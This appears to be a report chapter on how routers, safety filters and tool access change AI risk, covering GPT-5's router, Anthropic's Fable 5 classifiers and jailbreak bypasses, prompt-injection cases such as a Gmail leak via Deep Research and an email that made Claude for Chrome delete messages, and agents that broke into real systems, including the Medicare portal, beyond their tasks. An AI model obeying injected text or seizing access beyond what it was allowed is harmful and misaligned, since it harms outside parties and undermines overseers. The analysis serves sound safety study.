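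The developer could catch this by keeping a separate set of sensitive requests and recording where each version of the router sends them. This takes little work because nobody has to grade any answers, and a few dozen requests would reveal a fall from 80% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the resulting rise in failures directly, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would have to grade about 3,200 answers from each version. But unless the set distinguishes plain requests from ambiguous ones, the routing check would miss a router that started sending the wrong ones to the fast model.

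### The first week

GPT-5's router had problems almost immediately. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025) reports Altman's statement that the automatic switcher had at times made GPT-5 perform significantly worse. He promised better decision logic and a clearer indication of which model was active. The following week he told reporters that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Fortune, 2025).

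OpenAI did not publish how many requests went to the wrong model. The drop in quality suggests that the fault sent hard questions to the fast model. If so, the affected users were also served by a model that was less resistant to jailbreaks.

Many users objected to more than the malfunction. Some had thought GPT-5 was a single model and felt that OpenAI had taken away their control, and some suspected it of deliberately deceiving them. Others missed the older models, which OpenAI had removed without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, which received 10,000 upvotes, from a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, raised the limits on reasoning and said it would display the model in use.

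OpenAI changed the mix of models again when it brought back GPT-4o, as many users wanted. On OpenAI's test for sycophancy, where lower is better, GPT-4o had scored 0.145, the new fast model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040, so the change moved part of the traffic back to the most sycophantic of the three. OpenAI had already deployed GPT-4o for over a year, which is some reassurance about its other risks, but an assessment of GPT-5 could not cover the combination of GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

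The launch also greatly increased the use of reasoning models. According to figures from Altman in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the share of users who used one on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The formula needs shares of requests, so these shares of users cannot be used in it directly, but they show how much a new default can change, within days, the mix of models people use.

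### How reliable routers are

Outside researchers have little direct evidence about commercial routers, because companies rarely publish routing decisions. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Goldman that his lab had found routing both promising and inconsistent. He compared perfecting a router to building a recommendation system like Amazon's, which takes years and many specialists. He was discussing answer quality. Safety is probably harder to get right, because risky requests are rare and the router gets few examples to learn from.

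You also suspected that GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models and combined their replies, which would explain contradictory answers, but he could not confirm it. OpenAI's description, in which the router picks a model for a request, does not support this. A simpler explanation is that successive messages in a conversation went to different models.

People sending risky requests may also try to influence the router. OpenAI told users that writing "think hard about this" could bring in the reasoning model. Someone who wants the model less resistant to jailbreaks might therefore try to make a harmful request look short and easy. Jailbreak tests that address each model separately cannot measure how often this works, so testers have to attack the system with the router switched on and record which model answers.

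Outsiders can't always tell whether a system has a router. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, told Goldman that developers have combined models in this way since about 2018, and that nobody outside OpenAI can say whether GPT-4 had a router too.

### Routing as a safeguard

By September 2025, OpenAI was also using the router to protect users by sending messages that suggested acute distress to a reasoning model, even if the user had been talking to the fast model. This was a quick way to improve the answers because it didn't require retraining the models that wrote them. Anthropic later used a related method, having Claude Fable 5 pass flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8.

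The safety routing applied message by message, as Nick Turley explained at the time, so the model could change in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI applied it both to people who had left the choice to the router and to people who had selected a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o, which overrode the second group's choice. In August, users had demanded to keep GPT-4o, some of them because they relied on it in bad times. A month later, ChatGPT was switching them to a different model at those times.

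Both sides have a fair argument. A person in distress may find a sudden change of tone upsetting, and may hide their distress in future to avoid it. But a model that comforts people by agreeing with them can do harm when they are most vulnerable, and OpenAI had just measured GPT-4o's tendency to agree. Whether the switch helped depends on how the two models behave in such conversations, which the formula represents as r.

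On 3 October OpenAI reversed this routing and began sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster than the reasoning model. OpenAI had updated Instant with the help of mental health experts and said that it now handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model did. This is the right kind of reason for a routing change because it compares the two models on the requests that will move, but the announcement gave no figures.

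The comparison soon went out of date, because on 12 November OpenAI replaced Instant with GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the new Instant did slightly worse than the October version on difficult test conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, though still better than the August version. GPT-5.1 Thinking improved on mental health. Early measurements on real traffic pointed to a slight improvement in Instant's handling of mental health, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI tested the new weights before release, but the addendum does not address whether Instant was still the right model to route people in distress to.

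OpenAI said in the addendum that it would keep measuring undesired responses after launch and might respond by "routing to specific safer models". Measuring live traffic has the advantage of including the router's effects. But serious cases are very rare, so a small trial gives wide margins of error.

### What became of the router

OpenAI gradually withdrew the automatic choice between fast and slow models, and its release notes record most of the steps:

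| Date | What OpenAI changed |
| --- | --- |
| 12 November 2025 | Kept the router in GPT-5.1 under the name Auto, and let Instant do some reasoning of its own |
| 11 December 2025 | Ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and Go subscribers |
| 17 March 2026 | Moved automatic switching into a settings menu for paying users |
| 14 September 2026 | Ended it for Plus and Pro subscribers, except for safety |
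| 7 October 2026 | Began using one model, GPT-6 Sol, for paying users at every thinking level below Pro |

The December change also affected safety routing. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by Wired, writes that free users' messages that showed signs of distress were no longer forwarded to models better suited to them. OpenAI answered that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, did better on safety tests. A better average score makes the system safer overall, but the users who had been forwarded could still be worse off if Instant handles their conversations less well than the model they would otherwise have reached.

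OpenAI said its motive was to "maximize choice". The Decoder points to speed, since reasoning models can take minutes to answer and most people don't want to wait.

While the router shrank, OpenAI kept changing the fallback models. In April 2026, and again in July, it replaced the mini model that took over when users ran out of their Instant allowance. Neither replacement appeared in the model menu, so users could not try it in advance. In mid-2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Plus and Go subscribers moved to the mini version after 160 messages in three hours. Few people send that many messages, but those who do may include the people most attached to the chatbot, for whom a test of emotional reliance matters most. A developer who tests only the main model would miss the later part of their conversations, which the mini model answers.

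Users could not always tell when the router had acted. ChatGPT displayed a sign that it was thinking when they selected the reasoning model themselves, but the sign might not appear if Instant handed the request over to that model and the reasoning was brief.

With GPT-6, a setting took over much of the old router's job. The same model now answers at most thinking levels, so a paying user who moves from Instant to High changes the reasoning effort but not the weights. Business customers can still let ChatGPT add extra thinking automatically. ChatGPT also still switches models in some cases. For example, subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro get GPT-5.6 Thinking, a model from the previous generation. In October, OpenAI's release notes listed GPT-6 Luna as the model for free users, while its help page listed GPT-5.6 Luna. A gradual rollout may explain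 the difference, but free users could not have told from these pages which model's test results applied to them.

Automatic routing has since returned in agents. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working between conversations, each with its own computer in the cloud. At first they ran on GPT-6 Astra. Five weeks later, Sood (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* that OpenAI was adding GPT-6.1 Terra, with more models to follow, and that a dot would choose the best model for each task and could use several models on the same task.

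For an agent, the effect of routing can build up over a task. In another invented example, a task has 50 steps, and one serious mistake at any step spoils it. If a model makes such a mistake on 0.1% of steps, independently each time, about 4.9% of tasks fail. If a router gives ten of the 50 steps to a cheaper model that makes such a mistake on 1% of steps, about 13.1% fail. The average failure rate per step is still below 0.3%, which might look acceptable to anyone who tested the steps one at a time.

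## Safeguards: one model released with different protections

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights as two products: Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as "two configurations" of one model. They differ in their safeguards, so comparing them shows which parts of a safety assessment depend on the filters and which on the model.

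### How Fable 5's filters work

In April, Anthropic had withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public, partly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 with new safeguard classifiers. These screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request in one of Claude's apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it and the app notifies the user. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

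By default, the API instead blocks a flagged request and returns a reason, and no other model answers unless the programmer has arranged for it. In the launch tests, Fable 5 made no progress on simulated cyberattacks, but Anthropic ran those tests in blocking mode, and nobody tried to evade the filters. In the apps, Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests, so a user still has access to roughly Opus 4.8's hacking ability.

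A classifier can miss harmful requests or flag harmless ones, and Anthropic chose to accept more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers flag anyway. Someone who tricks a classifier slightly will then often get help only with one of these probably harmless requests. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in biology and chemistry it covered most requests. Waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

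Testers attacked the cybersecurity filters before launch. Anthropic ran a bug bounty, offering to pay outsiders for any faults they found. In over 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful uses. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

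### Which test results the two products share

Anthropic ran some tests on Mythos 5, to see what the model can do without filters, and others on Fable 5, to see what the public gets. Whether a result for one product holds for the other depends on what the test measures:

| What the test measures | Example | Does the result carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Can the unfiltered model exploit a software flaw? | Yes, as an upper limit on what a Fable 5 user could get |
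| Propensity | Does the model take reckless actions to finish a task? | Mostly, because the filters rarely intervene |
| Strength of safeguards | How often does a jailbreak get past the cybersecurity filter? | No, because Glasswing's Mythos 5 has that filter lifted |

The upper limit is useful because it holds even if every filter fails. For example, Anthropic judged that the unfiltered model fell short of its threshold for helping develop new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though this was much less clear than for earlier models. If that judgement is right, no jailbreak of Fable 5 can give a user help that meets the threshold. Anthropic treats the model as dangerous for known kinds of weapons, so the case for release there rests on the filters and other protections, and the capability tests show only how much depends on them.

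Anthropic also relied on the shared weights when it assessed propensities. It measured misbehaviour such as deception in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar. Such an inference is weaker when a company corrects behaviour without changing the weights. In testing, the new model responded worse than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, but businesses that use the same weights through the API don't get that prompt.

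Filters can also lower a model's ordinary test scores. Anthropic's next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again share one model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its filters on. The lower score therefore understates what the shared weights can do.

Even with the same capabilities, the two products carry different risks. Because Fable 5 was open to everyone, Anthropic had to consider that a misbehaving model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments, two dangers it had not counted for Mythos Preview. Both depend on where people use the model, which a capability test cannot measure. Filters also give no protection if someone steals the weights. Anthropic thought a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant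 chance of reaching the unfiltered biology capabilities that way.

### A limit that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against requests for help building frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the system card. When this one acted, Fable 5 kept answering but gave less effective help, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

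The original system card ruled out defaulting to a less capable model, although some press coverage described the safeguard as secret model switching. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said the program would default to a less capable model. The system card listed three other methods: modifying the prompt, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning typically trains a small set of extra weights and attaches them to the model. This blurs the line between configuration and weights, since a customer could get answers from altered weights under an unchanged model name.

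Researchers noticed the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects their objections. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a nonprofit research group, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. On 10 June the company apologised and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

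Anthropic's explanation appears in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so the company could release it sooner and with few false alarms. This reasoning has some merit because an attacker who cannot tell when a filter has acted has trouble learning to avoid it. But hidden limits make outside testing unreliable. A researcher who measured how much Fable 5 could speed up AI development would have received weakened answers and mistaken them for the model's best. A visible fallback at least lets the researcher exclude those answers.

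The repair also changed the safeguards of a released product. In the system card's changelog for 11 June, Anthropic lists new descriptions of the safeguard and the removal of a footnote about the model's alignment under the old version, but no new tests of the visible version.

### Suspension and return

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who worked for Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both products for everyone.

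The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. Anthropic had not changed those safeguards since the launch, but the government had new evidence about them. Such evidence can weaken the basis of a safety assessment even when the system stays the same.

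The order also covered Mythos 5, which Glasswing members were already using with the cybersecurity filters lifted. A way to bypass those filters adds no risk to that product, so the Amazon report alone cannot explain why Mythos 5 was suspended, though a wider concern about foreign access to the model could.

Anthropic objected that the finding was too minor to justify withdrawing a product. It tested weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. The company argued that new releases would essentially stop if governments applied this standard to the whole industry.

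These comparisons are good evidence that the reported outputs did little harm. They are weaker evidence about the filters, which had let through something Anthropic meant them to block. To learn whether similar methods could obtain anything worse, a developer has to attack the filters further.

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the less protected product, to a set of vetted US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide on 1 July. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the new safeguards and those in place when the government ordered the suspension. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

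The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, and an attacker can try it more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The company also keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The stronger filter causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how many.

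Developers and governments had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

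By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first point. An agreed scale could help settle which discoveries should trigger a new assessment and which need only a repair.

### Tightening, loosening and lifting a filter

The classifier added in July made Fable 5 stricter. Anthropic had no reason to repeat its capability tests, because the model was the same and the public could get less out of it. But a retrained classifier can miss attacks that the old one caught, so a developer should run the earlier jailbreaks again. The developer should also check for new false alarms, because each one sends a harmless request to the fallback model, which may handle it less well. Both checks are quick compared with a full assessment and, as with an urgent prompt repair, can run after the stricter classifier is deployed.

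On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology filter. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results or understand their symptoms. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, but that model was now Opus 5, so the people asking them also got answers from different weights than before.

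Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally flag harmful requests and dual-use research, but did not publish how many it missed. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how much more accurate the classifier became and how much more lenient. In an invented example, the old classifier flags 99.9% of harmful biology requests and 20% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ (the measure Gupta and Tanwisuth used for refusals) of 3.93. The new one flags 3% of harmless requests, a fall of 85%. If d′ has not improved, the new classifier catches 98.0% of harmful requests and misses 20 in 1,000 instead of 1. To keep catching 99.9%, it would need a d′ of 4.97. Anthropic says the classifier did get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the 85% fall could also have happened without that improvement.

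With Fable 5.1, Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity filter to let the model look for flaws in software, though not write exploits for them. With this and other refinements, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. In June the government had acted after a report that people could get Fable 5 to find flaws, which anyone could ask Fable 5.1 to do a few months later.

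A developer that makes a filter sort the same categories more accurately mainly needs to test the safeguards again. Permitting a new category also raises the question of how much an attacker could gain from the permitted work alone. Capability tests on the unfiltered model can help answer this, and Anthropic had run such tests on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also attacked Fable 5.1's new filters itself, and commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated attacks from the security company Gray Swan. It found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Fable 5.1 had new weights, however, so Anthropic would have had to prepare a full system card even without the filter change. The August change came between releases, and when Anthropic announced it, the company mentioned outside advice on the rules but no outside attacks on the retrained classifier.

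Anthropic also lifts the filters for particular subjects for people it has vetted, which it calls trusted access. Glasswing members got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters. For biologists, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry filters and keep the cybersecurity ones. Organisations apply through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026).

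Once a developer removes a filter, safety depends on the people who have access. An assessment of trusted access should check whether the vetting would catch a dishonest applicant, whether an outsider could take over an approved account, and whether monitoring would reveal misuse. A harmful request that a filter misses gives an attacker one answer, whereas a wrongly approved applicant can ask anything in the unlocked subject for as long as the account stays open. Anthropic thought that the unfiltered Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a single mistake in vetting could be serious. The developer can reuse its capability tests, but the results that describe the worst case for the public describe what approved users get every day.

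Loosening a filter needs more scrutiny than tightening one, because missing a dangerous request does the most harm and is the hardest error to detect. Users complain within hours when a filter blocks a harmless request, but someone who gets dangerous help has good reason to keep quiet.

### The November 2026 hold

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed on 30 November that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

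*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also announces a separate decision to delay training the company's next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly intended to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

A filter that is adequate for one model can be inadequate for a stronger one. The expected harm from missed requests is roughly their number times the harm each can do. If a new model makes each missed request ten times as dangerous, the filter has to miss a tenth as many to keep the total the same. A developer therefore has to reassess a filter whenever a stronger model is put behind it, even if the filter hasn't changed.

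In June, Anthropic responded to imprecise filters by making them very broad and releasing Fable 5 anyway. This time it held the models back, at a commercial cost, within weeks of its stock market debut. Broad filters can make up for a classifier that confuses harmless requests with harmful ones, but they help less against people who know how to disguise a request. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei gives no figure for the standard the classifiers have to meet, so outsiders cannot judge how far short they fall or when they are ready.

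## Tool access: giving the same model more to act with

Tools extend what a model can do, unlike filters, which limit what a user can get from it. Adding a tool doesn't change the weights, but it can turn a system that describes an action into one that carries it out.

### From text to action

A model calls a tool by writing a request, which the harness carries out. To make a tool available, the harness adds a description of it to the model's input, giving the tool's name, its purpose and the information it needs, such as a date for a calendar tool. The harness checks each request against the operator's rules and runs the tool through whatever account the operator or user has connected.

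The effects of a tool call depend on the tool's code and on the permissions of the account it uses. The same email tool may be able only to read messages through one account but also to delete them through another. A developer who records only which tools a system has will therefore miss some important changes to their code or permissions. Where a system needs an affordance to do its job, *The Loss of Control Playbook* suggests limiting the permissions that come with it. For example, an agent that summarises email doesn't need permission to delete messages.

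Tool descriptions are part of the model's input, so adding a tool also changes the prompt. This can shift the model's behaviour even in conversations where it never uses the tool.

### What a new tool adds

Most obviously, tools let a model act on what it knows. A chatbot that knows how to attack a server can explain the method to someone, who then has to carry it out. With a terminal, which lets it run commands on a computer, the same model can try the attack itself, read the error message and try again. The person no longer needs the skill or the patience, and nobody has to look at each step before it happens.

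Tools also bring in text from strangers. A web page or an email enters the model's input alongside the operator's instructions, and the model may obey a command hidden in it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) describes a case found by the security company Radware. An attacker could send someone an email with hidden instructions, and when ChatGPT's Deep Research agent read the inbox, it would leak data from the inbox without the victim clicking on anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Radware saw no sign that attackers had used it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable*.

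Deep Research could leak the data because it had several tools at once. It could read private email, the email contained a stranger's text, and the agent could request web addresses. Requesting an address is enough to send data out, because the data can be part of the address. Willison, the programmer who found the changes to Grok's prompt, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Take away any one part and this kind of theft fails:

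| Tools connected | Private data | Text from outsiders | Way to send data out | Can a hidden instruction steal data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff-written company files, read-only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incoming email, read-only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Web browsing | No | Yes | Yes | No, there is nothing to steal |
| Company files and web browsing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer who tested the file tool and the browser separately would find that neither can leak data, but if an operator then connected both, the system could. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Checking which of the three parts a new tool supplies takes a few minutes, but it covers only data theft. If an agent can delete files, a hostile instruction alone is enough to make it do damage.

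### What a system can do now and what it could reach

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability according to the affordances available to a system. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any possible set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus what it could come to do from its present position, for instance by obtaining more affordances.

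An agent with a web browser but no email account cannot send an email now, so emailing is not a contextual capability, but it is a reachable one if the agent can sign up for a free account. Adding a calculator would barely expand this agent's reachable capabilities, whereas a terminal would let it download and run other software. An agent might also get more access by asking for it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that advanced future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting them new affordances.

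Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any proposal to change a system's affordances. Taken literally, this would require an audit for adding a calculator, and it would be unworkable for products whose users connect and disconnect applications all day. A narrower rule would require an audit only when a change significantly enlarges what the system can reach. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, offers a way to apply such a rule. It classifies systems by the actions they can carry out, such as running code, searching the internet or changing permissions, and reserves the closest scrutiny for the riskier ones. Under this framework, replacing one search engine with another needs little attention because the agent can still only search.

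The framework calls these actions "capabilities", which can cause confusion. In its terms, connecting a terminal gives the system a new capability. Sharkey and colleagues would say it gives the model a new affordance, which lets it use an absolute capability it already had.

### How much equipment changes the results

The cleanest way to measure a tool's effect is to run the same model on the same test with and without the tool. OpenAI published such comparisons when it released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. On that year's AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, o4-mini scored 92.7% without tools and 99.5% when it could write and run Python programs, a drop of more than 90% in its error rate. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, Python and web browsing raised o3's score only from 20.3% to 24.9%. A program can check a calculation completely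 but helps less with questions that depend on obscure knowledge.

The harness can matter as much as the tools. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, reported results on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the findings of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the harness that Kapoor's team built for the benchmark and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness for programming. The team then corrected grading errors by hand, which raised the score to 95%, but only the first increase, of 36 points, came from the harness. If CORE-Bench had tested dangerous abilities, with a danger threshold of, say, 60%, changing the harness alone would have moved the model past it.

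Anthropic reported two results about tools when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In one, Mythos 5 used protein design software without human help. It chose where on a target protein a new molecule should attach, selected and ran the design programs, and recovered when they failed. It matched or beat skilled human operators, and nine of the 14 targets yielded strong candidates for drug design. Anthropic did not compare Mythos 5 with itself without the software, so the result does not show how much the tools contributed.

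Another of Anthropic's tests suggests that some of the skill needs no tools. Using reasoning alone, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's outer shell. Anthropic considers this ability promising but also risky, because someone could use it to help design dangerous viruses. Withholding design software would therefore not remove all of the biological risk.

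The other result concerned memory. Anthropic had Fable 5 play *Slay the Spire*, a card game, and gave it files for keeping notes. The files improved its play three times as much as they had improved Opus 4.8's. Anthropic reported only this ratio, not the size of either gain. The same tool helped the stronger model more, so a developer cannot measure a tool's effect once and assume that the figure holds for the next model.

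Stronger models do not always need more tools. Earlier Claude models struggled with the game *Pokémon FireRed* even with a harness that gave them maps and other help. Fable 5 finished it using only images of the screen, so removing the extra tools would not have stopped it from finishing the game.

### Wider access for coding and browser agents

OpenAI launched Codex, an agent that writes and tests software, on 16 May 2025. It worked in a sealed cloud environment, with no internet access during tasks. On 3 June OpenAI let users turn internet access on. Access stayed off by default, and users could limit Codex to chosen websites and to requests that fetch information without sending any.

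OpenAI's documentation warned users that internet access exposed them to prompt injection, theft of code or passwords, and malicious downloads. With the network off, a hostile instruction hidden in a project's files could have made Codex damage the project but not send its code to anyone. Once the network was on, Codex could have followed the same instruction and sent the code to an attacker. A test run with the network off might have measured exactly how often Codex followed hidden instructions and still have missed the most serious result, stolen code.

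Browser agents have even more access, because they act inside websites where the user is already logged in. In August 2025, Anthropic began a trial of one, Claude for Chrome, with 1,000 subscribers, and published results from 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. Without the new protections, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email claimed that the user had to delete messages for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. With the protections, which included permission for each website and confirmation before risky actions, the success rate in autonomous mode fell to 11.2%. For four kinds of attack that exist only in browsers, such as form fields invisible to people, it fell from 35.7% to zero.

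These numbers are useful because Anthropic tested the new access itself. A jailbreak test in an ordinary chat would have measured whether the user could misuse Claude, but the new danger was that a website could use it against the user. A rate of 11.2% was still high for an agent with access to someone's email, so the small trial was sensible. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer protections, though on a different test.

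The harm from a given attack success rate depends on how often the agent encounters attacks. If a million people each use a browser agent that reads 200 pages a day for them, and one page in 100,000 is hostile, the agent encounters 2,000 hostile pages a day. At a success rate of 11.2%, 224 attacks succeed each day, and at 1%, 20 do. Before the operator added the browser, none did, because no hostile page could reach the model. An operator who widens access from a few approved sites to the whole web can multiply the number of successful attacks even if the model resists each one as well as before.

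### Internet access by mistake

Access can also widen by mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta told one of its models to hack into a fictitious company inside a test environment, but the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. Meta said that Irregular, a contractor that helped run the tests, had mistakenly let the model connect to the internet. Anthropic said that the same error by Irregular led to three cases in which its own models hacked outside companies. Irregular said that it had resolved the issues and was developing a new standard for safe testing.

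In these cases the instruction to attack was deliberate and would have been harmless in a sealed environment, but one network setting made the intrusion real. The people who approved the test had presumably judged a different configuration from the one that ran. A program inside the environment that tried to contact an outside address and reported any success would have caught the mistake, which a reviewer could not have found by reading the plan.

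Developers can also be slow to notice what an agent does with its access. OpenAI's staff learned of one escape only in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it. An expert quoted that month in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* described an incident in which an agent found a vulnerability, obtained credentials and moved through several systems. The expert argued that testers have to evaluate the whole sequence of an agent's actions, because a score for a single answer doesn't measure it. Such an agent can do more as it works, because each set of credentials gives it new access.

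### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs and found that its agents had also entered Australian government websites. The most serious case involved the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public site with figures from Australia's national health insurance system.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. In June, OpenAI was running an experimental model that it did not intend to release and which lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to answer from published statistics.

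The agent first tried to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but failed. It turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It ran commands, read internal files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

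OpenAI had given the agent a live internet connection to look for public information, but not a login to the portal or permission to run commands there. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, control of the server was a reachable capability, and the agent gained it during a task about skin medicines. Agents did something similar at Victoria's health department, where they found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. Any list of approved tools would have included a web connection, but not control of the server or access to the reporting system.

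Some of the facts are in dispute. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its code sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no login, so the agent might only have followed the site's directions. OpenAI published its fuller account three days later. A guest entrance can explain why the agent needed no password, but not how it ran commands on the server. Martin noted that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, which would settle the matter.

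OpenAI's own descriptions also differ. It told the Australian agency by email on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Stolen credentials could have given the agent access to more systems.

Other evidence makes an innocent explanation less likely for the agents as a group. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records to study swarms of agents that it linked to OpenAI and that were active in May and June. Martin reports that these agents, while trying to retrieve ordinary data, used known attack techniques, including SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a field meant for something else. OpenAI replied that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing.

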